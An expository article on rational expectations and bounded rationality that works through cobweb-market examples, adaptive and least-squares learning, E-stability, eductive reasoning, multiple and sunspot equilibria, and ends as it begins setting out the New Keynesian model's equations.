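# Rational expectations and bounded rationality: how learning models change the conclusions of equilibrium analysis

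## How expectations enter an economic model

Rational expectations is the assumption that people's forecasts match those implied by the model they are in, given their information. Economists need some assumption about expectations because most economic decisions depend on a guess about the future. Farmers decide what to plant based on the price they expect at harvest, and a worker who signs a two-year wage contract has to guess how much inflation will reduce its value. These guesses help determine the outcomes people are trying to predict. If enough farmers expect a high price for onions, they plant so many that the price turns out low. A model with this feedback has no solution until the economist specifies how people form their expectations.

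Rational expectations assumes from the start that people's forecasts are consistent with the model's own predictions. It has been the standard choice in macroeconomics (the study of inflation, output and employment across a whole economy) since the 1970s. The alternatives are called bounded rationality, which covers any assumption that people have limited knowledge, computation or reasoning and use workable rules instead of full optimisation. Sometimes the choice between them doesn't change where the model predicts a market will end up, but in other cases it determines whether the model predicts that the market will settle at all, or that a central bank can bring inflation down without a recession.

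### A market where suppliers commit before they know the price

The standard teaching example is a market for a crop that cannot be stored. Suppliers choose their output one season before they sell it, so they must act on the price they expect. Economists call this the cobweb model because its prices and quantities trace a web-like pattern on a graph. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) used it to introduce the rational expectations hypothesis, and *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) still uses it to introduce the alternatives.

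Two equations describe the market. Buyers want less when the price is high, and suppliers bring more when they expected a high price, give or take the weather:

quantity demanded = a − b × price

quantity supplied = c + d × expected price + weather

The price moves until the two quantities are equal. Solving for it gives

price = (a − c)/b − (d/b) × expected price − weather/b,

which has the general form

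price = μ + α × expected price + shock.

Here μ collects the constants, and the feedback coefficient α is how much the outcome changes when the average expectation rises by one unit. In the crop market, α equals −d/b. It is negative because suppliers who expect a high price bring more to market, and the extra output pushes the price down. Its magnitude is large when supply responds strongly to price and demand responds weakly.

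In asset markets, α is positive instead of negative. An investor who expects a share to be worth more next year will pay more for it now, so today's price is roughly next year's expected price plus the dividend, divided by one plus the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, α is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so a rise in the expected price raises today's price by almost as much. Storage can also create positive feedback in a commodity market. When Muth let traders in his model store the crop, a higher expected price for next season raised today's price because traders bought more to store.

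The price equation gives a price for any expectation, even an unreasonable one. The market-clearing outcome in one period, given people's beliefs, is called a temporary equilibrium, a notion Evans and McGough trace to the economist John Hicks. It lets economists study mistaken beliefs without giving up supply and demand. In each period, people hold some belief, the market clears at a new price, and people may revise their belief before the next period.

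Some numbers help. Let buyers demand 100 − 5 × price, let suppliers bring 12 + 6 × expected price, and leave out the weather. Then

price = 17.6 − 1.2 × expected price.

Only an expected price of 8 turns out to be correct. If suppliers expect 8, they bring 60 units, and buyers take 60 units at that price. This is the rational expectations equilibrium, a state in which beliefs produce outcomes that confirm them.

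Now suppose that suppliers start out expecting 10, and from then on simply expect last season's price. Economists call such forecasts naive.

| Season | Expected price | Actual price | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.6 | −4.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 10.88 | +5.28 |
| 3 | 10.88 | 4.54 | −6.34 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 12.15 | +7.60 |

Each season the price lands on the other side of the equilibrium price of 8, and 1.2 times as far away as before. By the ninth season the formula gives a negative price, so straight lines no longer describe the market sensibly. If α had been −0.8, the same naive suppliers' forecasts would have converged to the equilibrium price. Naive forecasts converge if and only if α lies between −1 and 1.

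Whether prices settle depends on how suppliers forecast as well as on the slopes. Suppose suppliers use adaptive expectations, a fixed rule that moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest price. If they move it halfway, the forecast goes from 10 to 7.8 to 8.02, and prices run 5.6, 8.24, 7.98. The market that exploded under naive forecasts now settles almost at once. In this example, prices converge for any adjustment share below about 91 per cent. They also converge if suppliers forecast with the average of all past prices, for reasons explained by the theory of learning.

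### Muth's definition

Muth objected to all such formulas because there was little evidence that they resembled the way the economy works, and because they offered no guidance on how expectations would change if the market changed. He proposed that expectations, being informed predictions, are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. More precisely, for a given set of information, firms' expectations "tend to be distributed" about "the prediction of the theory". More generally, people's subjective probability distribution of outcomes tends to be distributed about the objective one, which is the distribution the theory generates.

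In the crop market, rational expectations means that suppliers expect the mean price the model generates, given what they know when they plant. If the weather is unpredictable, they expect a price of 8 every season, and the actual price varies around 8. If they can foresee part of a shock, such as a drought already under way at planting time, their expected price changes by the amount the model implies.

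The definition is weaker in some respects than its reputation suggests. Muth stated explicitly that it does not make entrepreneurs' predictions perfect or identical, and that their calculations need not resemble the economist's equations. Individual errors are harmless as long as they are not strongly correlated with one another. The definition does rule out a common error that someone could have predicted from the available information.

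Muth's main theoretical argument for rational expectations was about profit. If the theory forecast prices substantially better than firms did, an insider who knew the theory could make money by speculating in stocks of the commodity, running a firm, or selling forecasts to other firms. That opportunity disappears once the average forecast matches the theory's. But as DeCanio (1979) pointed out in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, competition eliminates bad forecasters only if good forecasts are not too costly or difficult to obtain. DeCanio also found the literature "strangely vague" about how anyone would arrive at rational expectations.

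Muth also had some evidence. In a naive cobweb model, a forecast above the equilibrium price leads to a price below it, so forecasts and outcomes should be negatively related. Studies of reported business expectations found a positive relation, with forecasts moving in the right direction but by less than the outcome. Rational forecasts would show this pattern because they leave out the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. The timing of farm cycles also conflicted with the naive model, which produces a full cycle every two production periods when there are no outside shocks. The observed peaks for several commodities were more than three periods apart. Muth was cautious about this comparison because shocks that last for several seasons could also lengthen a cycle. The evidence counts more against naive forecasting than for rational expectations, since a moderately sensible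 rule of thumb might have passed the same tests.

### Rational for one, or rational for all

Rational expectations are a property of everyone's beliefs together, not of one person's alone, as the crop market shows. Suppose that in season 2 one supplier knows the whole model and forecasts the rational expectations price of 8, while all the others expect 5.6. The price turns out to be 10.88, so the supplier misses by 2.88, and will miss by more in every following season as the swings grow. To forecast 10.88, the supplier would have had to know that everyone else was naive.

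With positive feedback, the rational expectations forecast can do worse than the naive one. Suppose α is 0.95, the rational expectations price is 100, and last period's price was 110. If all but one forecaster expect 110 again, the price will be 109.5. Their forecasts are off by 0.5, while the one forecaster who expected 100 is off by 9.5. Evans and McGough conclude more generally that having rational expectations is usually rational only when everyone else has them too.

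Thomas Sargent, one of the economists who brought rational expectations into macroeconomics, writes in *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* (1993) that the assumption requires individual rationality and mutual consistency of perceptions about the environment. Muth's profit argument bears on the first requirement but gives much less support to the second. A clever trader in a naive market earns money by forecasting the price that naive expectations produce, and whether such trading moves the price towards 8 depends on details that the argument leaves out.

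### Why economists gave up adaptive expectations

Despite this difficulty, rational expectations spread quickly through macroeconomics in the 1970s. It displaced adaptive expectations, which the large forecasting models of the 1960s used in various forms. Adaptive expectations let people repeat the same error indefinitely. Suppose inflation rises by one percentage point every year and people close half of the gap between their forecast and the outcome. Their forecasts end up two points too low and stay there, and nobody in the model notices. In a 1971 paper on investment, Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott objected that the gap between forecast and actual prices under adaptive expectations would be "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible" (quoted in Moll, 2024, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*).

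The best adjustment share depends on the environment, so equally rational suppliers can use different rules in different environments. Muth had already worked out a case that shows how. If every supply shock is permanent, as with a new technology, adaptive expectations are the rational forecast, with an adjustment share of b/(b + d). In the numerical example that is 5/11, or about 0.45. If every shock lasts only one season, the best share is zero, because a bad harvest this year doesn't help predict next year's.

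The core of the Lucas critique, named after a paper Lucas published in 1976, is that people choose their forecasting rules to suit the conditions they face, including government policy. When the policy changes, the rules change too, so an equation fitted under the old policy is a poor guide to the new one. For example, if a central bank lets every burst of inflation persist, last year's inflation is the best forecast of this year's, and a statistician will estimate that people give it a weight of one in their forecasts. If the bank starts bringing inflation back to target within the year, last year's figure no longer helps predict this year's, and the right weight falls to zero. A model that keeps the old weight will misjudge the effects of the new policy, however well it fitted past data.

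Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), used this to attack nearly every large model then in use. Those models made expected inflation depend on past inflation alone, with weights that added up to one, and Lucas and Sargent objected that no one had ever offered a general principle to justify this. They could also point to models of the late 1960s, which implied that the United States could keep unemployment at 4 per cent by accepting inflation of 4 per cent. On that logic, the inflationary 1970s should have had the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s, but the decade had the highest since the 1930s. Oil prices also rose steeply, so this was not a clean experiment, but the predicted trade-off had plainly failed to hold.

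The replacement also removed a free parameter. Under adaptive expectations, the economist can set the adjustment share to whatever value makes the model fit. Under rational expectations with permanent shocks, the share has to be b/(b + d), and both of those slopes already appear in the model, one in the demand equation and the other in the supply equation. This link, called a cross-equation restriction, leaves fewer parameters to estimate and gives economists a way to test the model against data. Sargent, quoted by Moll, later explained that rational expectations won because it eliminated people's expectations as free variables "while adding no free parameters".

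### What it costs to bring inflation down

A disinflation shows most clearly why the treatment of expectations matters. Suppose output falls one per cent below normal for a year whenever inflation is one percentage point lower than people expected when they set wages and prices. Inflation has been 8 per cent, everyone expects 8, and the central bank cuts it to 2 and keeps it there.

With adaptive expectations that close half the gap each year, expected inflation goes 8, 5, 3.5, 2.75 and so on. Output falls short by 6 per cent in the first year, then by 3, then by 1.5, and the losses eventually add up to 12 per cent of one year's output. The total loss is the same whether the bank lowers inflation over three years or ten, because expected inflation has to fall by six points and, under this rule, each point requires two points of forecast error.

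Under rational expectations, the same disinflation can occur without any loss of output. If the bank announces the cut before people set their wages and prices, and they believe it, expected inflation falls to 2 per cent immediately, so the lower inflation surprises nobody. But if people think there is an even chance that the bank will leave inflation at 8 per cent, their rational forecast is 5 per cent, and output falls by 3 per cent in the first year if the bank does make the cut.

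Sargent and Neil Wallace pushed the logic to its limit in the mid-1970s, in a 1975 article and in a companion paper, Wallace and Sargent (1974), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Economic Policy*. A stripped-down version of the argument takes two equations. Output depends on how far the money supply exceeds what people expected:

output = normal output + θ × (money − expected money) + shock

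The central bank follows a rule that responds to last year's slump or boom, with some unavoidable noise:

money = g × last year's output gap + noise

People know the rule and can see last year's output, so only the noise in the money supply surprises them. The number g, which measures how vigorously the bank fights recessions, drops out of the output equation, so output behaves the same way under any systematic rule. This is the policy-ineffectiveness result. Bennett McCallum observed that both admirers and critics had cited the article almost always for this one conclusion, and that its model was "rather orthodox".

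The first equation needs a justification, since it is odd that money surprises should affect output. Lucas and Sargent argued that producers see the price of their own product before they see prices in general. When all prices rise unexpectedly, many producers mistake the rise for stronger demand for their own product and produce more. A central bank can exploit this confusion only by surprising people, which it cannot do systematically if they know its rule.

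The result depends on flexible prices as much as on rational expectations. Stanley Fischer showed in 1977 that if workers and firms fix wages for more than one period, a central bank can steady output even when everybody forecasts rationally, because it can respond to news that arrives after they have signed their contracts. The more lasting lesson was that economists have to evaluate a policy as a rule that people understand and respond to.

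### Bounded rationality and its varieties

Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, had already published a quite different criticism when Muth wrote. He doubted that people could do the calculations that economic theory attributed to them. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. One example is a house-seller who sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it instead of working out the best achievable price. Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each player meant considering about 10²⁴ legal lines of play, and searching for any clearly winning position cut the number to fewer than 100. *Rationality, bounded* (2008), Simon's later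 dictionary entry, defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computation.

Muth and Simon wrote a book on production planning with two colleagues, but they drew opposite conclusions about rationality. Muth cited Simon's view that theories of rational behaviour fail to explain observed changes over time, and answered that dynamic models "do not assume enough rationality". More recent models have strengthened Simon's case. In economies where households differ in wealth and income, a household with rational expectations can forecast interest rates only by forecasting how wealth will be distributed across the entire population. Moll thinks it self-evident that nobody choosing a mortgage does this, and the calculation is difficult even on economists' best computers.

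Most macroeconomic work on bounded rationality departs less from full rationality than Simon's house-seller does. In most of it, people still choose sensibly given their forecasts, but the forecasts need not be right. Sargent described the programme as a retreat from mutual consistency that replaces the model's perfectly informed people with something like working econometricians. Christopher Sims called the field a "wilderness" because people can be imperfectly informed in a great many ways, and the complaint persists. Still, most proposals fall into four groups, which differ in how they assume people use the evidence they have.

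In one group of learning models, suppliers believe that the price follows a simple equation, estimate its coefficients from past data, and re-estimate them every season. This is adaptive learning. Unlike adaptive expectations, it lets experience change the forecasting rule as well as the forecast. In another group, people choose among ready-made rules and gradually switch to whichever has been forecasting well. Evans and McGough list several rules that participants in laboratory forecasting experiments appear to use, including naive forecasts, adaptive expectations, averages of past prices, and trend-chasing, which adds a fraction of the latest price change to the latest price.

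In level-k reasoning, people form expectations by thinking through how others will respond, rather than by learning from data. They know how the market works but reason for only a few rounds, the number of which is k. In the crop market, someone who assumes that everyone else expects a price of 10 works out a price of 5.6. Someone who assumes that everyone else has reached 5.6 works out 10.88, and a third round gives 4.54. The naive suppliers produced these same prices over several seasons, but here one person works them out before planting. In this particular market, each additional round leads further from the equilibrium price of 8.

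In the remaining group of models, people forecast with a model that is too simple, however diligently they learn. Suppose the price depends on both fuel and fertiliser costs, but suppliers track only fuel. If the two costs tend to rise together, suppliers will give fuel too much weight, because it also picks up the effect of fertiliser costs. More data will not correct this. Suppliers can settle on the best version of a wrong model, and because they plant according to its forecasts, those forecasts affect the price.

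## When agents can learn the rational expectations equilibrium from data

Suppose suppliers know which variables move the price and that the relation is linear, so they only have to estimate its coefficients. Evans and McGough defend this standard form of adaptive learning with what they call the cognitive consistency principle, which holds that the people in a model should be about as smart as economists. Economists usually forecast by running a regression, so the suppliers do too.

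Least squares, the usual regression method, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared forecast errors. With enough data, it recovers the coefficients of any fixed, stable process. But the crop market isn't fixed while suppliers are learning, because each time they revise their estimates they plant differently, which changes the relation they are trying to estimate. Whether their estimates converge to the rational expectations equilibrium depends on the feedback coefficient α.

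### One season of least-squares learning

Take the market in which naive forecasts exploded, price = 17.6 − 1.2 × expected price, and add a fuel cost that suppliers can see before they plant. Measure it from its normal level, and let it be 2 above or 2 below normal, equally often. Expensive fuel cuts supply, so for given expectations each unit of fuel cost adds 1.1 to the price:

price = 17.6 − 1.2 × expected price + 1.1 × fuel cost + shock

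Suppliers don't know this equation. They believe that

price = φ₀ + φ₁ × fuel cost + noise,

which is their perceived law of motion, the equation people think generates the data. Say that after 19 seasons their estimates are φ₀ = 10 and φ₁ = 1. This season fuel is 2 above normal, so they expect a price of 12 and plant for it. If the shock is zero, the market clears at 17.6 − 14.4 + 2.2 = 5.4. The suppliers have overshot by 6.6. They add the season to their records, run the regression again, and use the new coefficients to forecast season 21.

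Running the regression again on all the data gives the same answer as making a small correction to the old estimates. Two formulas do it:

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ + (1/t) Rₜ⁻¹ xₜ (pₜ − φₜ₋₁′xₜ)

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + (1/t)(xₜxₜ′ − Rₜ₋₁)

Here t counts seasons and φₜ is the pair of estimates (φ₀, φ₁) after season t. The pair xₜ holds the variables in the forecasting equation, which are the number 1 (for the constant) and this season's fuel cost. The forecast is φₜ₋₁′xₜ, the actual price is pₜ, and the last bracket in the upper formula is the forecast error. The fraction 1/t is the gain, the weight that suppliers give to the newest error. It shrinks as t grows because each new season is a smaller share of the data.

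Rₜ is a two-by-two table of running averages that records how large the forecasting variables have typically been and how far they have moved together. Its inverse, Rₜ⁻¹, determines how much a forecast error changes each coefficient. If fuel costs usually swing widely, a given error changes the fuel coefficient only slightly, and if two variables tend to move together, Rₜ⁻¹ divides the adjustment between their coefficients.

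Suppose high and low fuel costs have balanced out by season 20. R₂₀ then has zeros off its diagonal, and its diagonal entries are 1 and 4 because the square of the fuel cost is always 4. The correction is 1/20 × (−6.6) = −0.33 for the constant and half that, −0.165, for the fuel coefficient. Suppliers go into season 21 with estimates of 9.67 and 0.835.

### From perceived to actual coefficients

To see where these corrections lead, hold beliefs fixed for a moment and ask what the market does. Write the market as price = μ + α × expected price + δ × fuel cost + shock, put in the suppliers' forecast, and collect terms:

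price = (μ + αφ₀) + (δ + αφ₁) × fuel cost + shock

This is the actual law of motion, the equation that does generate prices when people act on their beliefs. It has the same form as the perceived one, with different coefficients. The rule that takes one pair to the other is called T:

T(φ₀, φ₁) = (μ + αφ₀, δ + αφ₁)

Suppliers who believe (10, 1) expect each unit of fuel cost to raise the price by 1. They therefore plant so much more when fuel is expensive that each unit of fuel cost lowers the price by 0.1, and T gives (5.6, −0.1). A rational expectations equilibrium is a pair of coefficients that T leaves unchanged. Setting φ₀ = μ + αφ₀ gives φ₀ = μ/(1 − α), and the same step gives φ₁ = δ/(1 − α). In the example, these are 8 and 0.5.

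Now let beliefs move a little at a time from the perceived coefficients towards the actual ones:

dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ

The symbol τ stands for a notional time, which need not match the calendar. An equilibrium is E-stable (short for expectationally stable) if small errors in beliefs die out under this equation. In the crop market the constant and the fuel coefficient obey the same rule. Call the distance of either one from its equilibrium value g. Then dg/dτ = (α − 1)g, so the distance after time τ is its starting value times e^((α−1)τ). It shrinks if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1. (In models where several coefficients affect one another, the condition is that every eigenvalue of the derivative of T has a real part below 1.)

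There is no lower limit on α, even though naive forecasts did badly at −1.2. With any negative α, suppliers who expect too high a price see a price below their forecast, so they lower their forecast. If α is strongly negative, the price lands far on the other side of the equilibrium, but this does no lasting harm as long as suppliers move their estimates only part of the way towards the observed price. When α is above 1, suppliers who expect too high a price see an even higher one, so they revise their estimates in the wrong direction.

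### Averaging past prices in the unstable market

When fuel is left out of the model again, suppliers have only a constant to estimate. They start by expecting a price of 10, because they have no data. After that, they forecast the average of the prices they have seen, which is the least-squares estimate of the constant.

| Season | Naive forecast | Forecast from the average | Price when suppliers use the average |
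|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 10.88 |
| 3 | 10.88 | 8.24 | 7.71 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 8.06 | 7.92 |
| 5 | 12.15 | 8.03 | 7.97 |
| 6 | 3.02 | 8.02 | 7.98 |

The two rules give the same forecasts for two seasons and then differ. In season 3, the naive suppliers forecast 10.88, the latest price. The others forecast 8.24, the average of 5.6 and 10.88, in which the two overshoots nearly cancel.

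If the forecast for season n is off by some amount, the price is off by α times that amount. Adding this price to the average multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − (1 − α)/n, which determines the whole path. With α = −1.2, the multiplier is 1 − 2.2/n, so it is −1.2 after the first season, −0.1 after the second, and between 0 and 1 from the third onwards. Averaging is a form of adaptive expectations in which the adjustment share shrinks as 1/n.

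With α = −5, a forecast that starts 1 unit too high is off by −5, 10, −10, 5 and −1 in the next five seasons, then lands exactly on the equilibrium in the sixth. So people may make large errors before they learn an equilibrium. With α = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2/n, which is always above 1. Suppliers who start at 10 when the equilibrium is 8 slowly raise their forecasts, reaching about 16.7 after a thousand seasons.

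### Why a differential equation can predict a noisy market

Those paths had no weather in them. Real suppliers would see prices scattered around whatever their beliefs produced, and a run of bad harvests could pull their estimates the wrong way. Bray and Savin (1986), in *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification*, studied a market of this kind, in which people regress past prices on an observable variable and plant one period ahead. The result that came out of their work and of Marcet and Sargent's is sharp. If α is below 1, the least-squares estimates converge to their rational expectations values with probability one. If α is above 1, the probability of convergence is zero. (At exactly 1 the formula μ/(1 − α) breaks down, and in general there is no equilibrium to learn.)

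Bray and Savin proved the positive half from first principles. Marcet and Sargent's *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (1989) covered a much wider class of linear models and added the negative half. It showed that the estimates can converge only to a rational expectations equilibrium, and that the equation dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ determines whether they can converge to a given one. Marcet and Sargent used a stochastic approximation method that Lennart Ljung had developed in control engineering.

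Season 20, when beliefs were (10, 1), illustrates the idea behind the proofs. Fuel was 2 above normal, and the correction was −0.33 to the constant and −0.165 to the fuel coefficient. Had fuel been 2 below normal, suppliers would have expected 8 and seen 5.8, and the same formula would have given corrections of −0.11 and +0.055. The two cases are equally likely, so the average correction is (−0.22, −0.055), exactly one twentieth of T(φ) − φ = (−4.4, −1.1). A single season can move an estimate the wrong way, as the low-fuel season does to the fuel coefficient, but the average correction always follows the direction given by the differential equation.

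Because the gain shrinks, beliefs come to respond to the average error rather than to individual shocks. In season 1,000, the new price moves the estimates by about a thousandth of the error. Over the next hundred seasons, beliefs hardly change, and the positive and negative shocks largely cancel. The rate at which the gain shrinks also matters. The gains 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so suppliers can recover from any starting point. The squares of the gains add up to only about 1.64, which keeps the accumulated effect of the noise bounded.

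QuantEcon's lecture *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* explains that the notional time τ is the sum of the gains so far. This sum grows roughly like the logarithm of t, so going from season 10 to season 100 takes as much notional time as going from season 100 to season 1,000. This is one reason why learning that converges in theory can do so very slowly in practice.

The stability condition does not depend on the table R. R also changes while people are learning, so the full system has more equations than dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ. But Marcet and Sargent showed that these extra equations are always stable near the equilibrium, so an economist can check stability from T alone. This is why E-stability became the field's standard tool. For many models the check takes a few lines, while a direct proof of convergence could take a whole paper. The check also applies outside farming. In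 a simple macroeconomic model where output rises by s per cent for every 1 per cent by which prices exceed expectations, α equals s/(1 + s). This is below 1 for any positive s, so people can learn the equilibrium.

### Sensible people making predictable errors

Suppliers who learn this way don't have rational expectations until they have finished learning. They treat the coefficients as constant, which is true only in the equilibrium, and Marcet and Sargent concede that the suppliers act on a "continually falsified assumption". An example in QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies*, an online edition of a chapter from Sargent's 1993 book, illustrates the size of the errors. The market, first studied by Margaret Bray, has price = 5 + 0.7 × expected price + shock, so the equilibrium price is about 16.7. People start by expecting 8, which makes the price 10.6 on average, and then form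 their forecasts by averaging past prices. An outsider who knew how they learn could have predicted the initial shortfall of 2.6. In the simulation, people continue to underpredict the price, but by less and less as their forecasts rise.

If everyone adopted the outsider's better forecast, the price would behave differently and that forecast would no longer be the best one. Bray and David Kreps found that correcting the forecast until no better one remains leads back to rational expectations. At that point people are still learning about some unknown feature of the economy, but they already know how everyone's learning affects prices. This is called rational learning, and it assumes the coordination of beliefs that least-squares learning was supposed to explain. An economist who wants to explain how people arrive at the equilibrium therefore has to accept that they make some predictable errors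 while they learn.

### Learning by reasoning alone

Roger Guesnerie asked in 1992 whether people could also reach an equilibrium by reasoning alone, before the market opens. Suppose that everyone is rational and knows the market equation, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. If such people can deduce the equilibrium, it is eductively stable.

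A milder version of the crop market shows how this could work. Let price = 14.4 − 0.8 × expected price, which also has its equilibrium at 8. Nobody expects a negative price, so the price can't be above 14.4. Everyone can work that out, so nobody expects more than 14.4, and the price can't be below 14.4 − 0.8 × 14.4 = 2.88. Everyone can work that out too, so the price can't be above 12.1. The next two rounds raise the lower limit to 4.72 and reduce the upper limit to 10.62. As the reasoning continues, both limits converge to 8.

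In the original market, with its slope of −1.2, the argument cannot narrow the range of possible prices, because expected prices between 0 and 17.6 allow any price between 0 and 17.6. Even if it were common knowledge that everybody expects a price between 7 and 9, people could conclude only that the price will lie between 6.8 and 9.2, which is a wider range.

Each round of reasoning applies T in full, so it multiplies the distance from equilibrium by α. The limits converge to the equilibrium only if α lies between −1 and 1, which in the crop market means that supply must respond less to price than demand does. Naive forecasts converge under the same condition. Least-squares learning moves beliefs only a fraction of the way towards T(φ), and converges as long as α is below 1. Suppliers can therefore learn the price of 8 from data in a market where they could not reach it by reasoning alone.

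The weaker condition seems the relevant one in a market that has run for decades under similar circumstances, because people have data to learn from. When a government announces a tax or other policy that nobody has lived under, people have no data to average yet and must rely on reasoning. Whether they reach the equilibrium then depends on the stricter condition and on how many rounds of reasoning they can manage, which is the subject of level-k models.

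### Choosing among several equilibria

Some models have more than one rational expectations equilibrium, and rational expectations alone is no basis for choosing among them. Evans and Honkapohja (2008), in *Learning in Macroeconomics*, treat stability under learning as a way to choose. Their example is a government that pays for part of its spending by printing money.

Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Let x be the factor by which prices rise each period, so that x = 1.25 means inflation of 25 per cent. People hold less money the more inflation they expect, say 1 − 0.4 × expected x in terms of goods, and the government has to raise 0.1 each period by printing. If people keep the same expectation from one period to the next, the money they carried over, shrunk by inflation, plus the 0.1 of new money must equal what they want to hold. That gives

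x = (money holdings)/(money holdings − 0.1).

Two values of x are self-fulfilling, 1.25 and 2, because the government can collect its 0.1 through either mild inflation on large money holdings or severe inflation on small ones.

If people learn from the inflation they observe, they can reach only the low-inflation equilibrium. When they expect x = 1.9, they hold real money balances of 0.24 and prices rise by a factor of only 1.71, so they keep lowering their forecast until it reaches 1.25. When they expect 2.05, prices rise by a factor of 2.25, so they raise their forecast. People can learn an equilibrium only if the slope of actual inflation with respect to expected inflation is below 1 there, which is the familiar condition. The slope is 0.25 at the low equilibrium and 4 at the high one. An economist who had picked the high equilibrium on other grounds would need to explain how people came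 to expect exactly 2.

Learning doesn't always narrow the possible equilibria to one. Sargent's chapter also describes an economy with two currencies. Under rational expectations, its exchange rate could settle at any of a range of values, because two currencies are equally good to hold if their relative price stays constant. When savers learn from experience, the exchange rate settles at a level that depends on their initial beliefs. Sargent called this "a weak reed" on which to rest a theory of exchange rates. Evans and Honkapohja's more modest claim, that learning usually leaves a much smaller set of plausible equilibria, is easier to defend than the claim that it always leaves one.

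### Learning to react to irrelevant signals

In some of the extra equilibria, people react to a signal that has nothing to do with the economy. Economists call this signal a sunspot, after the nineteenth-century idea that solar activity drove business cycles, though in these models it matters only because people believe it does. *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (Woodford, 1990) showed that learning need not eliminate such equilibria, though many economists would have liked it to. The paper models a monetary economy of overlapping generations, where people save money when young and spend it when old, and finds a learning rule under which the economy can converge to a sunspot equilibrium. This can happen even if people initially think that outcomes hardly differ between sunspot states.

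Evans and McGough have a linear model that makes the self-confirmation easy to follow. Let today's outcome y depend only on what people expect for tomorrow:

y today = α × expected y tomorrow

One equilibrium is y = 0 in every period. There are others if α = −2 and everyone watches a signal that on average reverses sign and halves each period, so that a reading of 1 today means an expected reading of −0.5 tomorrow. If people believe that y equals c times the signal, then at a reading of 1 they expect y to be −0.5c tomorrow, which makes y today equal to −2 × (−0.5c) = c. Their belief is therefore correct for any value of c.

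People who regress y on a constant and this signal will find that their estimate of the constant shrinks to zero, because T multiplies it by −2, which is below 1. Their coefficient on the signal stays roughly where it is, because T doesn't change it. They have no reason to stop reacting to the signal, since it predicts y. Sunspot equilibria also exist when α is above 1, but people cannot learn them because the estimated constant then drifts away from zero. Economists have since checked many models, with mixed results. Evans and Honkapohja report that people can learn sunspot equilibria in the basic overlapping-generations model, but apparently not in those real business cycle models (where changes in productivity drive fluctuations) that have such equilibria.

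### What the convergence results take for granted

In the same sunspot example, whether people can learn the equilibrium depends on the equation they estimate. If y is proportional to the signal, then y on average reverses sign and halves each period, so people could ignore the signal's level and forecast y from its own last value. The correct coefficient is −0.5. But if people use a coefficient b, their forecast for tomorrow is b² times last period's y, and the actual coefficient becomes −2b². Beliefs of −0.6 and −0.4 produce actual coefficients of −0.72 and −0.32, both further from −0.5. The slope of T at the equilibrium is 2, so people who forecast this way can't learn the equilibrium, though they could have learned it by watching the signal and the equilibrium path of outcomes is the same in both cases.

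More generally, whether an equilibrium is E-stable depends partly on the perceived law of motion. If people include variables or lags that play no part in the equilibrium, the condition for learning it can become stricter. What they know when they forecast can also matter, such as whether they have already seen today's outcome. If they leave out something that affects the price, like the suppliers who tracked fuel but not fertiliser, least squares can lead them only to the best version of a wrong model, an outcome economists call a restricted perceptions equilibrium.

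Agents may still be able to learn an equilibrium when some information is private. In a companion paper, *Convergence of Least-Squares Learning in Environments with Hidden State Variables*, Marcet and Sargent (1989) let different groups see different variables and found that the same kind of differential equation still governs learning. If learning converges, it converges to a rational expectations equilibrium relative to what each group can see. In one of their examples, two industries each watch the other's price for information about demand, with 18 coefficients to learn. Stability was impossible to work out by hand, so they computed it, and they used the learning equation to find the equilibrium.

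Convergence also depends on the rule people learn by. The convergence guarantees require the gain, which is the weight on the latest data, to shrink like 1/t. If people keep that weight constant, their coefficients never settle. Other rules can succeed where regression fails. Jasmina Arifovic used a computer method called a genetic algorithm to replace Bray's identical averagers with a varied population in which more successful forecasts spread. Sargent's chapter reports that this population sometimes found the equilibrium even with α above 1, where the E-stability test fails. Failing that test is therefore strong evidence that people who learn by regression will not reach an equilibrium, but weaker evidence that people who learn in other ways could not.

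Most of the results are also local. The crop market is an exception because it has a single equilibrium and T is a straight line, so suppliers reach the equilibrium from any starting point. In the money-printing economy, people's beliefs must start below 2. With noise, even that doesn't guarantee convergence, because an unlucky run of shocks early on, while the gain is still large, can push beliefs above 2. To get convergence with probability one in such models, theorists usually add a projection facility, a rule that keeps the estimates within a chosen region around the equilibrium, for example by having people ignore any observation that would move their estimates outside it.

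Marcet and Sargent interpret this as people discarding data that conflict with their prior views. In some models the rule has a natural justification, as in their model of investment, where the equations make sense only if beliefs stay within certain bounds. In others it seems to be there mainly to make the proof work, since whoever draws the region has to know roughly where the equilibrium is. If the region is badly drawn, beliefs can even get stuck at its edge, because the rule stops them from moving further out as the data suggest they should. Without the rule, the conclusions are weaker but still useful. According to Evans and McGough, people who start near an E-stable equilibrium then reach it with positive probability, which in some cases is close to one.

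## Interest-rate rules under rational expectations and under learning

In the crop market, the slopes of supply and demand determine the feedback coefficient. In a whole economy, the central bank partly chooses it, because when people expect more inflation, the effect on actual inflation depends on how much the bank raises its interest rate in response. A poorly chosen interest-rate rule can produce many rational expectations equilibria, or a single one that people can't learn.

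### The New Keynesian model

Economists usually study such rules in the New Keynesian model, where firms change their prices only occasionally, so a central bank can affect output as well as inflation. The basic version has three equations:

spending: y = yᵉ − s(i − πᵉ) + g

inflation: π = βπᵉ + κy + u

interest rate: i = φπ × π + φy × y

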